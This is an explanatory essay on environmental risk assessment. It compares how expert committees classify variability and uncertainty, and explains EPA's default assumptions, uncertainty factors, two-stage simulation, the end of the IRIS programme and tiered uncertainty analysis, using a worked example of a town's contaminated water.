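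Stern was right about the text, and Raffensperger largely conceded this in her response. But her point about decision rules holds, because people can deliberate well, agree on what they don't know, and still need a rule for deciding whether to permit a chemical in the meantime. The analytic-deliberative process helps them discuss such a rule but does not supply one. Raffensperger also thought the proposal would meet resistance because it shifts power, and she imagined a tired farmer asking whether another meeting would be worth her time.

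### Does it work?

The farmer's question was hard to answer in 1996. The National Research Council committee admitted there was "little systematic knowledge" about what works in public participation, partly because agencies rarely reported the results of their efforts. It also said that understanding a risk better does not guarantee a better decision.

The committee judges success by whether the science is sound and addresses the right questions, whether the right people took part and had a real influence, and whether the final synthesis is accurate and balanced. An agency could meet all of these criteria and still choose a policy that protects nobody. Similarly, the South Florida and Hanford cases are evidence that deliberation can change an analysis, but they don't show that it led to a cleaner wetland or a safer site.

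In his reply to Raffensperger, Stern called for systematic research to replace the advice that agencies were drawing from their own experience. A later National Research Council panel reviewed the research in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), which Stern also co-edited. The panel concluded that public participation, when done well, improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions and helps those involved take part in policy-making. This is a stronger endorsement than the 1996 committee could give, but it applies only to participation that is done well. It doesn't establish how likely an agency is to do it well, which the agency also needs to know when deciding whether to spend a year on deliberation.

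## Variability, parameter and model uncertainty, and deep uncertainty

Before paying for another study, an agency needs to know whether a study could answer its question. Research can't remove the differences in how much water people drink. It might establish how dangerous a contaminant in that water is, though perhaps not before the agency has to set a limit. All three committees sorted what is unknown about a risk into classes, but their classes differed.

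### Three classifications

The National Research Council committee of 1996 began with the common terms aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the physical world, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. One of its examples is a river with a 1-in-100 chance of overflowing its levee in a given year. Even if that figure is exactly right, there is aleatory uncertainty about the year in which the flood will come. There is also epistemic uncertainty about the figure itself, which may be wrong because the records of the river's flow are short or because changes in land use have altered the river.

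The committee added two more terms. Indeterminacy means that scientists don't know which of two models of a hazard applies. Ignorance means uncertainty that nobody has recognized. The committee found ignorance the most worrying, because it makes estimates look more certain than they are. Its example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which resulted from a surprising combination of improbable events.

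The 2009 committee set out its scheme in "Uncertainty and Variability", a chapter of the National Academies' *Science and Decisions*. It defined variability as true differences, for example between people, and uncertainty as missing or incomplete information. Smokers are 10 to 20 times as sensitive as non-smokers to lung cancer from radon, a difference that further research on radon will not reduce. The committee also warned of "unknown unknowns", factors that assessors are unaware of and therefore cannot include in standard calculations.

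The Institute of Medicine committee divided uncertainty into three classes. The first, variability and heterogeneity, covers natural differences in the environment, in people's exposure to a hazard and in their susceptibility to it. The second combines parameter and model uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right value of a number in an accepted model, such as the number of extra cancers per unit of dose. Model uncertainty means not knowing which model of cause and effect is right, for instance whether a low dose does any harm at all. The third, deep uncertainty, concerns fundamental processes or assumptions, and research is unlikely to reduce it before the decision is due.

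| What is unknown | 1996 | 2009 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome of chance and natural variation | Aleatory uncertainty | Variability | Variability and heterogeneity |
| The value of a number in an accepted model | Epistemic uncertainty | Uncertainty | Model and parameter uncertainty |
| Which model is right | Indeterminacy | Uncertainty | Model and parameter uncertainty |
| Basic processes that research won't clarify in time | No separate class | No separate class | Deep uncertainty |
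| Factors that nobody has thought of | Ignorance | Unknown unknowns | No separate class |

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) describes several of the many other schemes for classifying uncertainty. One, by van Asselt and Rotmans, lists five sources of uncertainty due to variability and seven due to limited knowledge.

### Where the schemes conflict

The committees disagreed on whether variability is a kind of uncertainty. The 2009 National Academies committee wanted assessors to keep the two conceptually separate. The Institute of Medicine committee acknowledged in a footnote that chemical risk assessors usually separate them, but it counted variability as uncertainty because other fields do and because variability can leave an official unsure what to decide. Each usage suits a different question. If a survey shows that 100 of a town's 1,000 residents drink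 five times as much water as the rest, officials know how residents differ but not how much a randomly chosen resident drinks.

The 2013 committee put model and parameter uncertainty into one class, which can hide an important difference. The 2009 National Academies committee distinguished between not knowing whether a compound causes cancer and not knowing how much cancer it causes at a given dose. An analyst can usually describe the second with a probability distribution. Rival theories of cause and effect are often hard to assign probabilities to, so the committee suggested treating each theory as a scenario with its own uncertainty analysis. An analyst might assume no effect in one scenario, an effect proportional to the dose in another, and a curved relationship in a third.

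The biggest difficulty is that the 2013 scheme's table of methods gives deep uncertainty a separate row, even though, according to a note under the table, the Institute of Medicine committee thought that both of the other classes "can be deep uncertainty". Deep uncertainty is therefore not a third kind. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* (2009) is clearer. It treats the nature of an uncertainty, its range and the degree of recognized ignorance as separate characteristics of the same piece of information. "Variability" and "model uncertainty" describe what an uncertainty is about, while "deep" describes how little anyone can do about it in the time available. For example, people probably differ in their susceptibility to mixtures of chemicals, but if nobody has a method for measuring those differences, the variability is also deep.

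The 2013 definition of deep uncertainty has to require both doubt about fundamental processes or assumptions and that research cannot reduce the uncertainty in time. The second requirement alone would make all variability count as deep uncertainty, including differences that a good survey has fully described.

Other fields define deep uncertainty differently. *Towards facing uncertainties in biofuel supply chain networks* (2023) uses the term when nobody can estimate a probability distribution for a quantity, though its upper and lower limits may be known. By that definition, a toxicity figure with known limits but no distribution is deeply uncertain even if a six-month experiment would settle it. The Institute of Medicine committee would call this parameter uncertainty.

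### A test for each class

The 2013 definitions suggest asking, for each unknown, whether research could reduce the uncertainty and whether it could do so before the decision is due. The next table combines these questions with the Institute of Medicine committee's goals for analyzing each class of uncertainty.

| Class | Can research reduce it? | What the analyst should deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Variability | No, but it can describe it better | Which groups differ, by how much, how much people differ within each group, and how sure these estimates are |
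| Parameter uncertainty | Yes, in principle | A range or distribution for the number, and its effect on the comparison of options |
| Model uncertainty | Yes, in principle | Results under each credible model, side by side |
| Deep uncertainty | Not before the decision is due | Scenarios of what could go wrong, whether each option would prevent it, whether to begin research anyway, and when to revisit the decision |

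Uncertainty about a number is not necessarily deep just because research cannot determine the number in time. If scientists agree on the model and on the number's limits, an official can still work with a range. Uncertainty that research could reduce is also not always worth reducing. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*, part of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a river's width. More measurements would reduce the uncertainty, but at some point it is better to stop measuring and describe the width with a probability distribution.

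The Institute of Medicine committee listed three typical signs of deep uncertainty. Scientists may not understand the underlying process, they may disagree fundamentally about it (as they do about AI catastrophe), or they may have no method for studying it. The committee thought that neither more data nor structured interviews with experts would help much when the key parties disagree about the model, the initial probabilities or how bad each outcome would be. An official still has to decide, explain the decision and reconsider it later, perhaps with the help of scenarios.

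Whether an uncertainty is deep depends on how soon the decision must be made. The 1996 National Research Council committee described how the artificial sweetener saccharin came under suspicion because rats that consumed it developed bladder cancer. Twenty years of further research suggested that the conditions under which this happens in rats may not apply to people. An official who had to decide within a year of the first results could reasonably call the uncertainty deep, but it was ordinary model uncertainty for someone who could wait two decades.

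Nobody knew in advance that the work would take 20 years. An analyst applying the time test has to forecast the progress of research, and this forecast may be as uncertain as the risk. An agency can also choose the forecast that suits it, saying that one more study would settle the question if it wants to delay, or calling the uncertainty deep if it doesn't want to pay for the study. The analyst can make the judgment easier to check by naming the study that would reduce the uncertainty and estimating how long it would take.

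Research can also leave people less sure than before. The 1996 committee accepted this, since a study may show that a problem is more complicated than anyone had realized. The 2009 National Academies committee claimed that, from a strictly Bayesian perspective, more information can never increase uncertainty if the analyst has described the uncertainty correctly, but this is true only on average over the possible results. Suppose an agency gives a 90% probability to the theory that any dose of a chemical does some harm, and 10% to the theory that low doses are safe. If a new result is nine times as likely under the second theory, Bayes' rule moves both probabilities to 50%, leaving the agency less certain which theory is right.

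### A contaminated water supply

An invented example shows how the classes differ. A town of 1,000 people has a contaminant in its water. Because people drink different amounts, 900 take in 1 unit of the contaminant and 100 take in 5 units. The lifetime risk of cancer per unit is somewhere between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000. The town is considering filters that would remove all of the contaminant for the 100 people who drink the most water.

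The difference between most residents, who take in 1 unit of the contaminant, and the heavy drinkers, who take in 5, is variability. Together the residents take in 1,400 units, and the heavy drinkers account for 500 of them. A more careful survey might find only 50 heavy drinkers, who would then account for 250 of 1,200 units. That would correct the town's estimate of the variability but would not change how much anyone drinks. The filters would change how much of the contaminant people take in. The Institute of Medicine committee described variability as something decision makers cannot control, which is too strong for differences in exposure.

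The uncertainty about the risk per unit is parameter uncertainty. Multiplying the risk by 1,400 units gives between 0.0014 and 0.14 expected cases, a hundredfold range. The filters remove 500 of the 1,400 units, and therefore 36% of the expected cases, whatever the risk per unit is. The town can decide whom to protect first without a better estimate of that risk, but it needs one if it has to show that the filters are worth their cost, because they would prevent about 0.05 cases at the high end of the range and 0.0005 at the low end.

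These calculations assume that harm is proportional to dose, which is a source of model uncertainty. If harm begins only above 5 units, nobody in the town is at risk and the filters prevent no cases. If harm begins above 3 units, only the heavy drinkers are at risk and the filters prevent every case. The share of cases the filters prevent stayed at 36% despite a hundredfold uncertainty about the risk per unit, but a change of model can move it to 0% or 100%.

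An analyst who reported only the range of 0.0014 to 0.14 cases would therefore have left out the uncertainty that matters most to the choice. The 2009 National Academies committee warned against this. It thought that measuring what is easy to quantify, such as how much water particular groups drink, may not be justified when the main doubts are about cause and effect.

The model uncertainty is also deep if research cannot resolve it before the town has to decide. Studying the town's residents would not help, because even the highest estimate implies 0.14 extra cases among people who will have hundreds of cancers from other causes. The National Research Council committee noted that studies of exposed populations generally cannot check such small risks. Laboratory work on how the contaminant acts in the body might settle whether there is a safe dose. If that work would take ten years and the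 town has to decide next year, the uncertainty is deep for this decision.

### Two-stage simulation

When an assessment contains many uncertain numbers, analysts often combine them by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each number and calculates the result. A two-stage simulation keeps uncertainty and variability apart by running one loop of draws inside another. The outer loop represents uncertainty, and each pass draws one possible value for the risk per unit, say 1 in 100,000. The inner loop represents variability. It keeps that value fixed, draws many people with different intakes and calculates the risk for each, so each outer pass produces one curve of risk across the population. In a study of pesticide residues, *Dissipation and Residue of Metalaxyl-M and Azoxystrobin in Scallions* (2022), the inner loop made 2,000 draws and the outer loop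 ran 500 times. The spread along each curve shows how people differ, and the distance between the curves shows how uncertain the analysts are.

With such a set of curves, an analyst can choose a group that matters to the decision and state how uncertain its risk is. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), on the European Food Safety Authority's methods, describes this as the purpose of separating variability from uncertainty. *Hierarchical Second-Order Monte Carlo Simulation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives a real example, the cancer risk to primary-school children from polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a group of air pollutants. For a child at the 95th percentile, whose risk is higher than that of 95% of the children, the researchers estimated a risk of about 2.5 in a million, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 5.7 in a million.

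Mixing the two kinds of draws in a single loop loses this information. Suppose a mixed simulation gives a 10% chance that a resident's risk is above the legal limit. This could mean that 100 of the 1,000 residents are certainly above it, and filters for their homes would solve the problem. It could also mean that there is a 10% chance that the whole town is above it, and the town may need a better estimate of the risk or treatment for the entire water supply. The school researchers' finding of a 60% probability that a child's risk exceeds one in a million is ambiguous in the same way, unless readers check the separate curves.

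Running two loops doesn't help if analysts put the wrong inputs in them. *Priority Control of Agricultural and Traffic Sources of Soil Heavy Metals* (2025) put the most influential input in the outer loop, whether or not it reflected missing knowledge. It then averaged all 2,000,000 results from 200 curves, which removed the differences between the curves that the outer loop was meant to show.

EPA has mixed variability and uncertainty without any simulation. It grades its standard estimates of industrial emissions from A to E, and gives an A when the data come from many randomly selected facilities. The 2009 National Academies committee objected that the grade does not reflect measurement errors, and that EPA does not carry the differences between facilities into the rest of the assessment.

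Treating a lack of knowledge as if it were chance can also make the total uncertainty look too small. *Navigating and attributing uncertainty in future tropical cyclone risk estimates* cites a review by Beven and colleagues, who found that analysts of natural hazards often do this by assuming a particular probability distribution. If that distribution has the wrong shape, drawing more samples from it won't reveal the mistake.

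### Do the classes depend on the model?

Some engineers and statisticians object that nobody can classify an uncertainty before choosing a model. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) discusses a definition under which an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining, not a property of the world".

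This could matter in earthquake forecasting. A committee on seismic hazards had advised analysts to rigorously separate randomness (aleatory uncertainty) from missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), and a National Research Council panel reviewed that advice in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*. Suppose one analyst treats earthquakes in a region as random events, while another models faults whose number, positions and stresses are uncertain. Since little is known about the faults, both arrive at about the same average hazard. But the analyst who models the faults attributes much more of the uncertainty to missing knowledge, and so reports different percentile curves around that average. An engineer can therefore use either analysis to design a building for the average hazard, but a design for the median or another percentile depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of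 model.

The panel compared this to betting on a coin toss. Before the toss, the outcome is a matter of chance. Once the coin has landed but is still covered, the outcome is fixed but unknown to the bettor. A rational bettor would offer the same odds in both cases. PNNL (2013) reached a similar result for nuclear reactors. It asked whether it matters how analysts class the uncertain inputs to a model of safety margins, and concluded that findings meant to support decisions are unlikely to be robust if analysts insist on the distinction.

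The critics are right that the classes are not fixed facts about the world, but this weakens the advice on drinking water less than the advice on earthquakes. The bettor has only one coin to bet on, while the town has 1,000 residents and can give filters to 100 of them. When an agency can identify the people who differ, their differences affect its options, however those differences are classified.

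Even these differences depend partly on what the agency can observe. If doctors cannot tell who is susceptible to a contaminant, cancer will seem to occur at random among people with the same intake. A genetic test might show that some of this apparent randomness comes from differences in susceptibility. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise. An analyst should therefore state which model and observations a classification assumes.

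The seismic panel also found one distinction that does matter to a decision, which is whether the estimated hazard is likely to change during the building's life. If new research pushes the estimate above a legal limit, the owner may have to strengthen the building at great expense, whereas a lower estimate brings only a modest gain. An owner who expects the estimate to change therefore has a reason to build more cautiously now. This supports asking what research could reveal and when, as in the 2013 committee's definition of deep uncertainty, more than it supports dividing all uncertainty into chance and ignorance.

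That question needs to specify the research. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not random, yet no amount of the usual data can reduce it. The proof uses a single unknown fact on which the usual data have no bearing, though one observation of another type removes the uncertainty completely. In the town's case, interviewing every resident about how much water they drink would never reveal whether there is a safe dose, but an experiment on how the contaminant acts in the body might. The answer may also depend on who gives it and when. *This Is What We Don't Know* (2020) describes epistemic uncertainty as personal, because scientists know different things, and as subject to change when new information arrives.

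Classifying uncertainties carefully cannot reveal that the analysts are studying the wrong thing. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* adds a class called ontological uncertainty for doubt about whether an analysis uses the right variables and categories. If the contaminant mainly harms children's development, a two-stage simulation of cancer risk will still produce a neat set of curves, but they will miss the main harm. The 2009 National Academies committee thought an agency could deal with unknown unknowns only through an interactive process that lets people detect and correct such mistakes in time.

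## Filling gaps with default assumptions and choosing between models

In the town with the contaminated water, the value of the filters depended on whether the contaminant has a safe dose, which nobody could find out in time. EPA repeatedly faces such gaps and fills them with standing assumptions, or defaults. According to the 2009 National Research Council report, the idea goes back to the Red Book committee, which accepted that choosing between the possible assumptions would require some policy judgment as well as science. But an agency that sets its assumptions in advance has less room to steer the result for a particular chemical, and it treats similar chemicals alike.

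Some defaults are easy to check, such as how much water a person drinks in a day. The contentious ones concern things nobody can observe directly, such as whether a chemical that gives rats tumours at huge doses gives people cancer at tiny ones.

### Two factors of ten

Suppose the highest dose at which rats show no harm is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. EPA typically divides this by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The result, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram per day, is the reference dose, a daily amount that EPA thinks is unlikely to cause appreciable harm over a lifetime, even to sensitive groups. EPA may divide further if the study was short or if important tests are missing.

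EPA calls these divisors uncertainty factors, a name the National Research Council committee disliked. Much of the hundredfold reduction is meant to allow for real differences, because people are generally more sensitive than test animals, kilogram for kilogram, and differ from one another. The name can lead people to think, mistakenly, that 10 milligrams is the real safe dose and that EPA has just added an extra safety margin.

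The tenfold factor for differences between animals and humans consists of two factors of about 3, one for how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a chemical and one for how strongly the tissues react to the chemical that reaches them. This lets EPA replace part of the default when it has data for only that part. For the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, EPA examined 14 published models of how the body handles the chemical and used the best-supported ones instead of the first factor of 3. It kept the second because it knew too little about how the tissues react.

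EPA had measurements of how quickly the kidneys of pregnant rats and pregnant women clear boron, and of how much kidney function varies among pregnant women. EPA used these data to lower the combined factor from 100 to 66, which in the example above would raise the reference dose from 0.1 to about 0.15 milligrams. Three outside reviewers supported the change. A scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, feared the precedent would lead EPA to drop protective factors on a "scrap of evidence".

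### Three curves through one rat study

With cancer, the most important gap is usually the shape of the dose-response curve below the tested doses. Saccharin, a sweetener that gave rats bladder tumours, is the extreme case. Estimates associated with a 1978 report from the Academies reportedly ranged from under one case of cancer to more than a million. The range comes from a secondhand source, so its endpoints may be inexact, but simple arithmetic shows how such a wide range can arise.

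In a hypothetical case, 10% of rats get tumours at 1,000 times the dose that 200 million people each consume, and rats and people are equally sensitive.

| How risk rises with dose | Risk per person | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the dose | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 |
| With the square of the dose | 1 in 10 million | 20 |
| With the cube of the dose | 1 in 10 billion | 0.02 |

All three curves fit the rat result perfectly, but their predictions for people differ a millionfold. Testing more rats at half the dose would not help much in choosing between them. In a group of 50, the curves predict about 2.5, 1.25 and 0.6 animals with tumours, and chance could easily hide differences that small.

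The first row shows EPA's default for carcinogens. EPA estimates the dose that causes a modest increase in tumours, often 10%, takes the lower confidence limit on that dose, and draws a straight line from there to zero. It uses another curve only if it knows enough about how the chemical causes cancer to justify one.

All three rows also assume that tumours in rats are relevant to people. For saccharin, later research described in *Analysis*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1996 report, cast doubt on this assumption. If the rat tumours don't carry over to people, the rat study gives no reason to expect any human cases, and choosing a curve more carefully would not have revealed this.

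### When to set a default aside

The saccharin case supports giving up a default when the evidence turns against it, but it is hard to decide how much evidence that takes. EPA staff used to start with the default and ask whether the data justified departing from it. In 2004 and 2005 EPA reversed this order, so that staff would examine all the relevant data first and use a default only if the data proved unusable.

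The National Research Council committee did not object to looking at evidence, but it feared that for some chemicals this would mean working through thousands of references and reopening old questions every time. One member objected more fundamentally that EPA wrote as if it used defaults because it lacked data. In this member's view, decades of data on many chemicals supported most defaults, and a few studies of one chemical would have to outweigh all those data to displace a default.

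The committee recommended that EPA depart from a default only when the alternative is "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible than the default. It compared this standard to proof beyond a reasonable doubt in court, and to the statistical convention of rejecting a hypothesis only when the data would be quite unlikely if the hypothesis were true. EPA would also publish specific criteria for each default, so that a company or university could see which experiments might change an assessment.

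EPA already had one good example. Some chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats by binding to a protein called alpha-2u-globulin, which then builds up in the kidney. Guidance from 1991 sets out what researchers have to show before EPA will disregard such tumours:

1. The protein is involved. Treated male rats must have more and larger droplets in certain kidney cells, the droplets must contain the protein, and other signs of the characteristic damage must be present.
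2. The protein is largely responsible for the tumours. This takes evidence from beyond the male rat, such as cancer studies in mice and female rats.

EPA's guidance on thyroid tumours was vaguer. It asked for "enough information" on how a chemical acts without saying how much that was.

Clear criteria for departing from a default can also leave it with little force. In 1996 Congress required an extra tenfold safety factor to protect infants and children from pesticides, unless EPA had data to justify a different one. EPA developed a systematic procedure for deciding whether to apply the extra factor, and found it unnecessary in 48 of 59 cases. Each decision may have been right, but by then EPA was treating the factor more as an open question than as a presumption.

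The committee set a lower standard for reporting an alternative alongside the default. The alternative only had to be "comparably" plausible, which could include a theory with less than an even chance of being right. The committee wanted a few such estimates, not every conceivable one. Some agencies ask panels of experts how probable each alternative is. The committee also discouraged EPA from routinely adding that a risk "may be as small as zero". Following this advice, an assessor looking at saccharin in 1978 would probably have left zero out, since the evidence for zero risk came later.

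Under the two standards, a rival theory exactly as convincing as the default is included in the assessment but does not change the number EPA uses to regulate. The committee justified this by the work that had gone into the defaults and the consistency they bring. This is still a choice about which mistake is worse, and the committee acknowledged that any set of defaults involves such a choice.

### Defaults that nobody wrote down

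EPA also makes assumptions it has never announced, which the committee called missing defaults. When it estimates cancer risk from animal studies, it generally treats all adults as equally susceptible. It does not calculate cancer risk from exposure in the womb.

The most important missing default is one for chemicals that nobody has tested properly. EPA will not apply a combined uncertainty factor above 3,000, so a chemical with too many gaps in its data gets no reference dose. A suspected carcinogen with too little data gets no estimate of its cancer risk. With few exceptions, EPA's air, water and waste programmes then treat these chemicals as if they posed no risk worth regulating. This can reward ignorance, because a factory that replaces a well-studied solvent with an unstudied one appears to reduce risk, whatever the new solvent does to people. AI models that nobody has tested for a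 dangerous ability raise the same question of what to assume when data are missing.

The National Research Council committee proposed that assessors start by giving an untested chemical the whole range of potencies found among tested ones, including some probability that it is harmless. They would then narrow the range using the chemical's structure and the results of short-term tests. The committee saw an obvious bias in this approach, since researchers may have picked chemicals for long-term testing because they looked dangerous. It thought the full system would take 10 to 20 years to build, though EPA could start sooner with cancer and a few other effects.

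### One method for cancer and other harms

By default, EPA assumes that most carcinogens carry some risk at any dose, but that for other harms the body's defences and repair processes cope with small doses, so the risk becomes negligible below some level.

The two methods also give officials different information. A cancer assessment estimates how many cases to expect at each dose, while a reference dose only separates exposures that are probably acceptable from those that may not be. Someone who takes in twice the reference dose does not necessarily face twice the risk, and EPA has no figure for the risk at either dose. An analyst comparing costs and benefits therefore can't say how much illness a rule would prevent by cutting exposure from three times the reference dose to two, and such benefits tend to get little weight.

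The committee wanted a single method for all harms. Assessors would consider how the chemical acts, what else people are exposed to and who is especially vulnerable, and then choose a dose-response curve. They would report a result such as "at this concentration, about 1 person in 10,000 will be affected", with an interval around the estimate. The reference dose would become the dose at which the risk is a small agreed level, say 1 in 100,000, with a stated degree of confidence.

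The committee claims, controversially, that many harms other than cancer have no safe dose for a population, even if every individual has one. Suppose an air pollutant reduces people's lung function, and each person falls ill once the dose passes a personal threshold. A healthy young adult may tolerate 100 units, while someone with severe lung disease who already breathes smoke may fall ill from almost any addition. If the thresholds of a million people are spread evenly from 0 to 100 units, a dose of 1 unit makes 10,000 people ill, 2 units make 20,000 ill, and a hundredth of a unit still makes 100 ill. The population's dose-response curve is therefore a straight line through zero.

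This argument holds only if some people are already so close to their own threshold that any added dose could harm them. If the most sensitive person could tolerate 5 units, the population would have a threshold at 5. The committee expected some people to be this close because other chemicals and existing disease had already used up their body's margin of safety. It cited a line of animal research in which two chemicals that acted in different ways did significant harm together, at doses where neither had an observable effect alone. Studies of fine particles in the air, and of lead and children's IQ, have found no apparent threshold. Researchers kept finding effects of lead as they looked at lower exposures.

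A toxicologist could object that this evidence comes from a few unusually well-studied pollutants and is a weak guide to the rest. The committee admitted that effects at very low doses are hard to measure against the background of ordinary disease. Yet its procedure assumes a straight-line relationship between dose and risk unless the data are good enough to reject it, so anyone who believes in a threshold has to disprove a relationship that nobody has confirmed at those doses. But thresholds are just as hard to confirm, because a true threshold looks the same in the data as a risk that merely becomes very low. EPA's recent guidelines had stopped using the word "threshold" for this reason.

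That answer puts the two assumptions on an equal footing, but it doesn't show that the straight line is right for a chemical with little data. The argument that some people are already close to falling ill also doesn't establish how steep the line is. If there are only a few such people, the risk at low doses is real but tiny, and an official may reasonably ignore it.

### Does caution pile up?

Critics have long accused EPA of choosing the cautious assumption at every step, which they say makes the errors multiply. If four assumptions each overstate a risk threefold, the final estimate is 81 times too high. The White House budget office made this complaint in 1990, as did Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, in 1992.

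Defenders reply that some of EPA's assumptions err the other way, particularly the unstated ones. The 2009 National Academies committee pointed out that people also misread EPA's upper bounds on cancer risk as covering all the uncertainty. If the true dose-response curve is a straight line, such a bound typically raises the estimate by no more than a factor of 2. It reflects only the variation among fairly uniform laboratory animals and makes no allowance for unusually susceptible people.

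Some evidence suggests that default assumptions do not generally overstate risk by a hundredfold or more. Estimates from animal studies have generally agreed with those from studies of people, and in several cases they were not cautious for the population as a whole. EPA concluded in 2004 that adding up cautious estimates for a mixture of chemicals overstates the total by a factor of about 2 to 5. A default can still be wrong for a particular chemical, as it seems to have been for saccharin.

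When an earlier National Research Council committee considered defaults in 1994, some members wanted EPA to prefer plausible assumptions that err towards protecting health, while others wanted scientific plausibility alone to decide. More data on how well past estimates performed would not settle this part of the disagreement, because it isn't about accuracy.

### The end of IRIS

For four decades EPA kept most of its toxicity work in the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a programme deliberately separated from the offices that write regulations. IRIS produced more than 500 assessments, which states and other countries also used. Salon's *A huge setback* (May 2026) reported on an internal memo in which David Fotouhi, EPA's deputy administrator, ended the programme. EPA had already moved most of the programme's scientists to other parts of the agency.

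Fotouhi gave the job of assessing toxicity to the offices that write the rules. He told EPA's staff to review past uses of IRIS assessments and cautioned against relying on the assessments in future regulations. They will stay online with a disclaimer. His main argument was the old one that accumulated caution can produce a "safe" level "orders of magnitude below naturally occurring levels in the environment".

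He pointed to ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize medical equipment. IRIS had concluded in 2016 that it was a more potent carcinogen than previously believed. (As a lawyer, Fotouhi had represented a company that uses the gas. EPA says he has met all his ethics obligations.) The estimate could be right even though a safe level below the natural one looks absurd, because natural exposure may cause some cancers too. But the number is useless as a target, since no regulation could reach it.

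EPA's press office said that the memo would not put people at risk, and that any change to a standard or permit would still require a process with public participation. Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for chemical companies, environmental groups and EPA, expected companies to cite the memo when challenging any limit based on an IRIS value.

The change brings assessors closer to the decisions they inform, as the 2009 committee wanted. But the committee also wanted to keep the roles of assessor and manager separate, which is harder when both are in one office. The committee had also proposed a risk-based definition of the reference dose. Salon described IRIS values as the highest safe level of exposure, which is the old definition. A journalist's summary is weak evidence, but it suggests that the new definition had not been widely adopted 17 years later.

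EPA was also short of time and money for its other work on chemicals. The National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that by mid-2026 the agency was falling further behind on its deadlines under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers industrial chemicals. A court had ordered it to finish ten risk evaluations by the end of the year, while congressional committees were considering cutting its budget. If the rule-writing offices can't keep up with the assessments they have inherited, more chemicals will go without a toxicity value, and EPA's unstated default is to treat such chemicals as if they were safe.

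## How much uncertainty analysis is enough

An agency with a backlog of chemicals has to decide how carefully to study each one, because time spent on one delays work on the others. The 2009 National Academies committee thought EPA had enough methods for analysing uncertainty but lacked guidance on when to use them. As a result, some people wanted the most sophisticated methods in every case, while others wanted to ignore uncertainty and rely on defaults and single estimates. The committee recommended tiered analysis, in which an analyst starts simply and adds detail only where it could change the decision.

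### Starting with a base case

The Institute of Medicine committee suggested starting with a base case, in which analysts treat every number and causal relationship as exact. For example, they might assume that 10% more pollution causes 1% more deaths from some disease. They then vary the 1%, say from 0.5% to 1.5%, and check whether the best option changes.

Suppose a city has 1,000 such deaths a year, counts each as a loss of $10 million, and is considering a rule that would cut pollution by 10%. In the base case the rule prevents 10 deaths a year, a benefit of $100 million. The range runs from 5 to 15 deaths prevented, or $50 million to $150 million. If the rule costs $40 million a year, it is worthwhile anywhere in that range, and the analysts can stop. If it costs $80 million, the choice depends on the true effect, so they have a reason to continue.

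When many inputs are uncertain, analysts can draw a tornado diagram. They vary one input at a time, hold the others fixed, and draw a bar showing how far the result moves. Inputs with long bars may deserve closer study, though they don't always affect the choice. In the town with the contaminated water, the risk per unit of contaminant was uncertain by a factor of a hundred, but this didn't affect which residents to protect first. Varying one input at a time also misses inputs that matter only in combination.

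The 2009 committee mentioned two published scales for the level of detail. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguished six levels. At level 0, analysts only identify the hazards and the ways a system could fail. At level 5, they produce a set of risk curves like those from a two-stage simulation. The International Programme on Chemical Safety, run jointly by three UN bodies, proposed four tiers in a 2006 draft, and WHO (2008) published the final guidance. The table applies the draft's tiers to the town's water.

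| Tier | Method | What the town would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Default assumptions | A single figure, such as 0.14 expected cancers |
| 1 | A systematic description of the uncertainties in words | The risk per unit is poorly known, and there may be a safe dose |
| 2 | Upper and lower bounds, and sensitivity analysis | 0.0014 to 0.14 cancers if harm is proportional to dose, and none if harm begins only above 5 units |
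| 3 | Probability distributions | How likely each level of risk is, for light and heavy drinkers |

The committee saw a continuum of methods rather than separate steps, so it endorsed neither scale. It wanted analysts and officials to agree on the level of detail when they plan an assessment, and to consider how much harm a wrong choice would do. An official who cares only about the 5% of people at greatest risk doesn't need an elaborate analysis of everyone else. An official who has to set a safe level regardless of cost may need only a cautious bound. One who compares costs with benefits needs a fuller description of both.

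Tiered analysis depends heavily on the range of values the analysts try. When no value between 0.5% and 1.5% changes the choice, they can stop only if they are reasonably sure the true value is in that range. The Institute of Medicine committee recognized this condition, but checking it may require some of the analysis the analysts hoped to skip.

A higher tier doesn't guarantee that the range reflects the full uncertainty either. For the Clean Air Interstate Rule in 2005, EPA ran a Monte Carlo simulation that covered some of the uncertainty about health effects and their monetary value. The simulation treated EPA's estimates of emissions and of how pollution travels as exact. EPA acknowledged these omissions in words, but its 95% intervals did not warrant 95% confidence.

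### Would perfect information change the decision?

In Recommendation 7 of the Institute of Medicine report (in the National Academies' *Synthesis and Recommendations*), the committee said that some description of uncertainty is always important, but that the decision at hand should determine how many analyses EPA carries out and of what kind. It suggested asking whether perfect information would change the decision. If EPA would regulate a chemical the same way whatever its exact dose-response curve turned out to be, further analysis of the curve is not worth doing.

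EPA's classification of carcinogens often fails this test, judging by *The Design of Risk Assessments*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report. EPA puts substantial resources into deciding whether a chemical is a known human carcinogen or only a likely one. In many regulatory settings, it then estimates the risk the same way for both. The committee saw no reason to spend time on the distinction unless someone had given a clear reason for it during planning.

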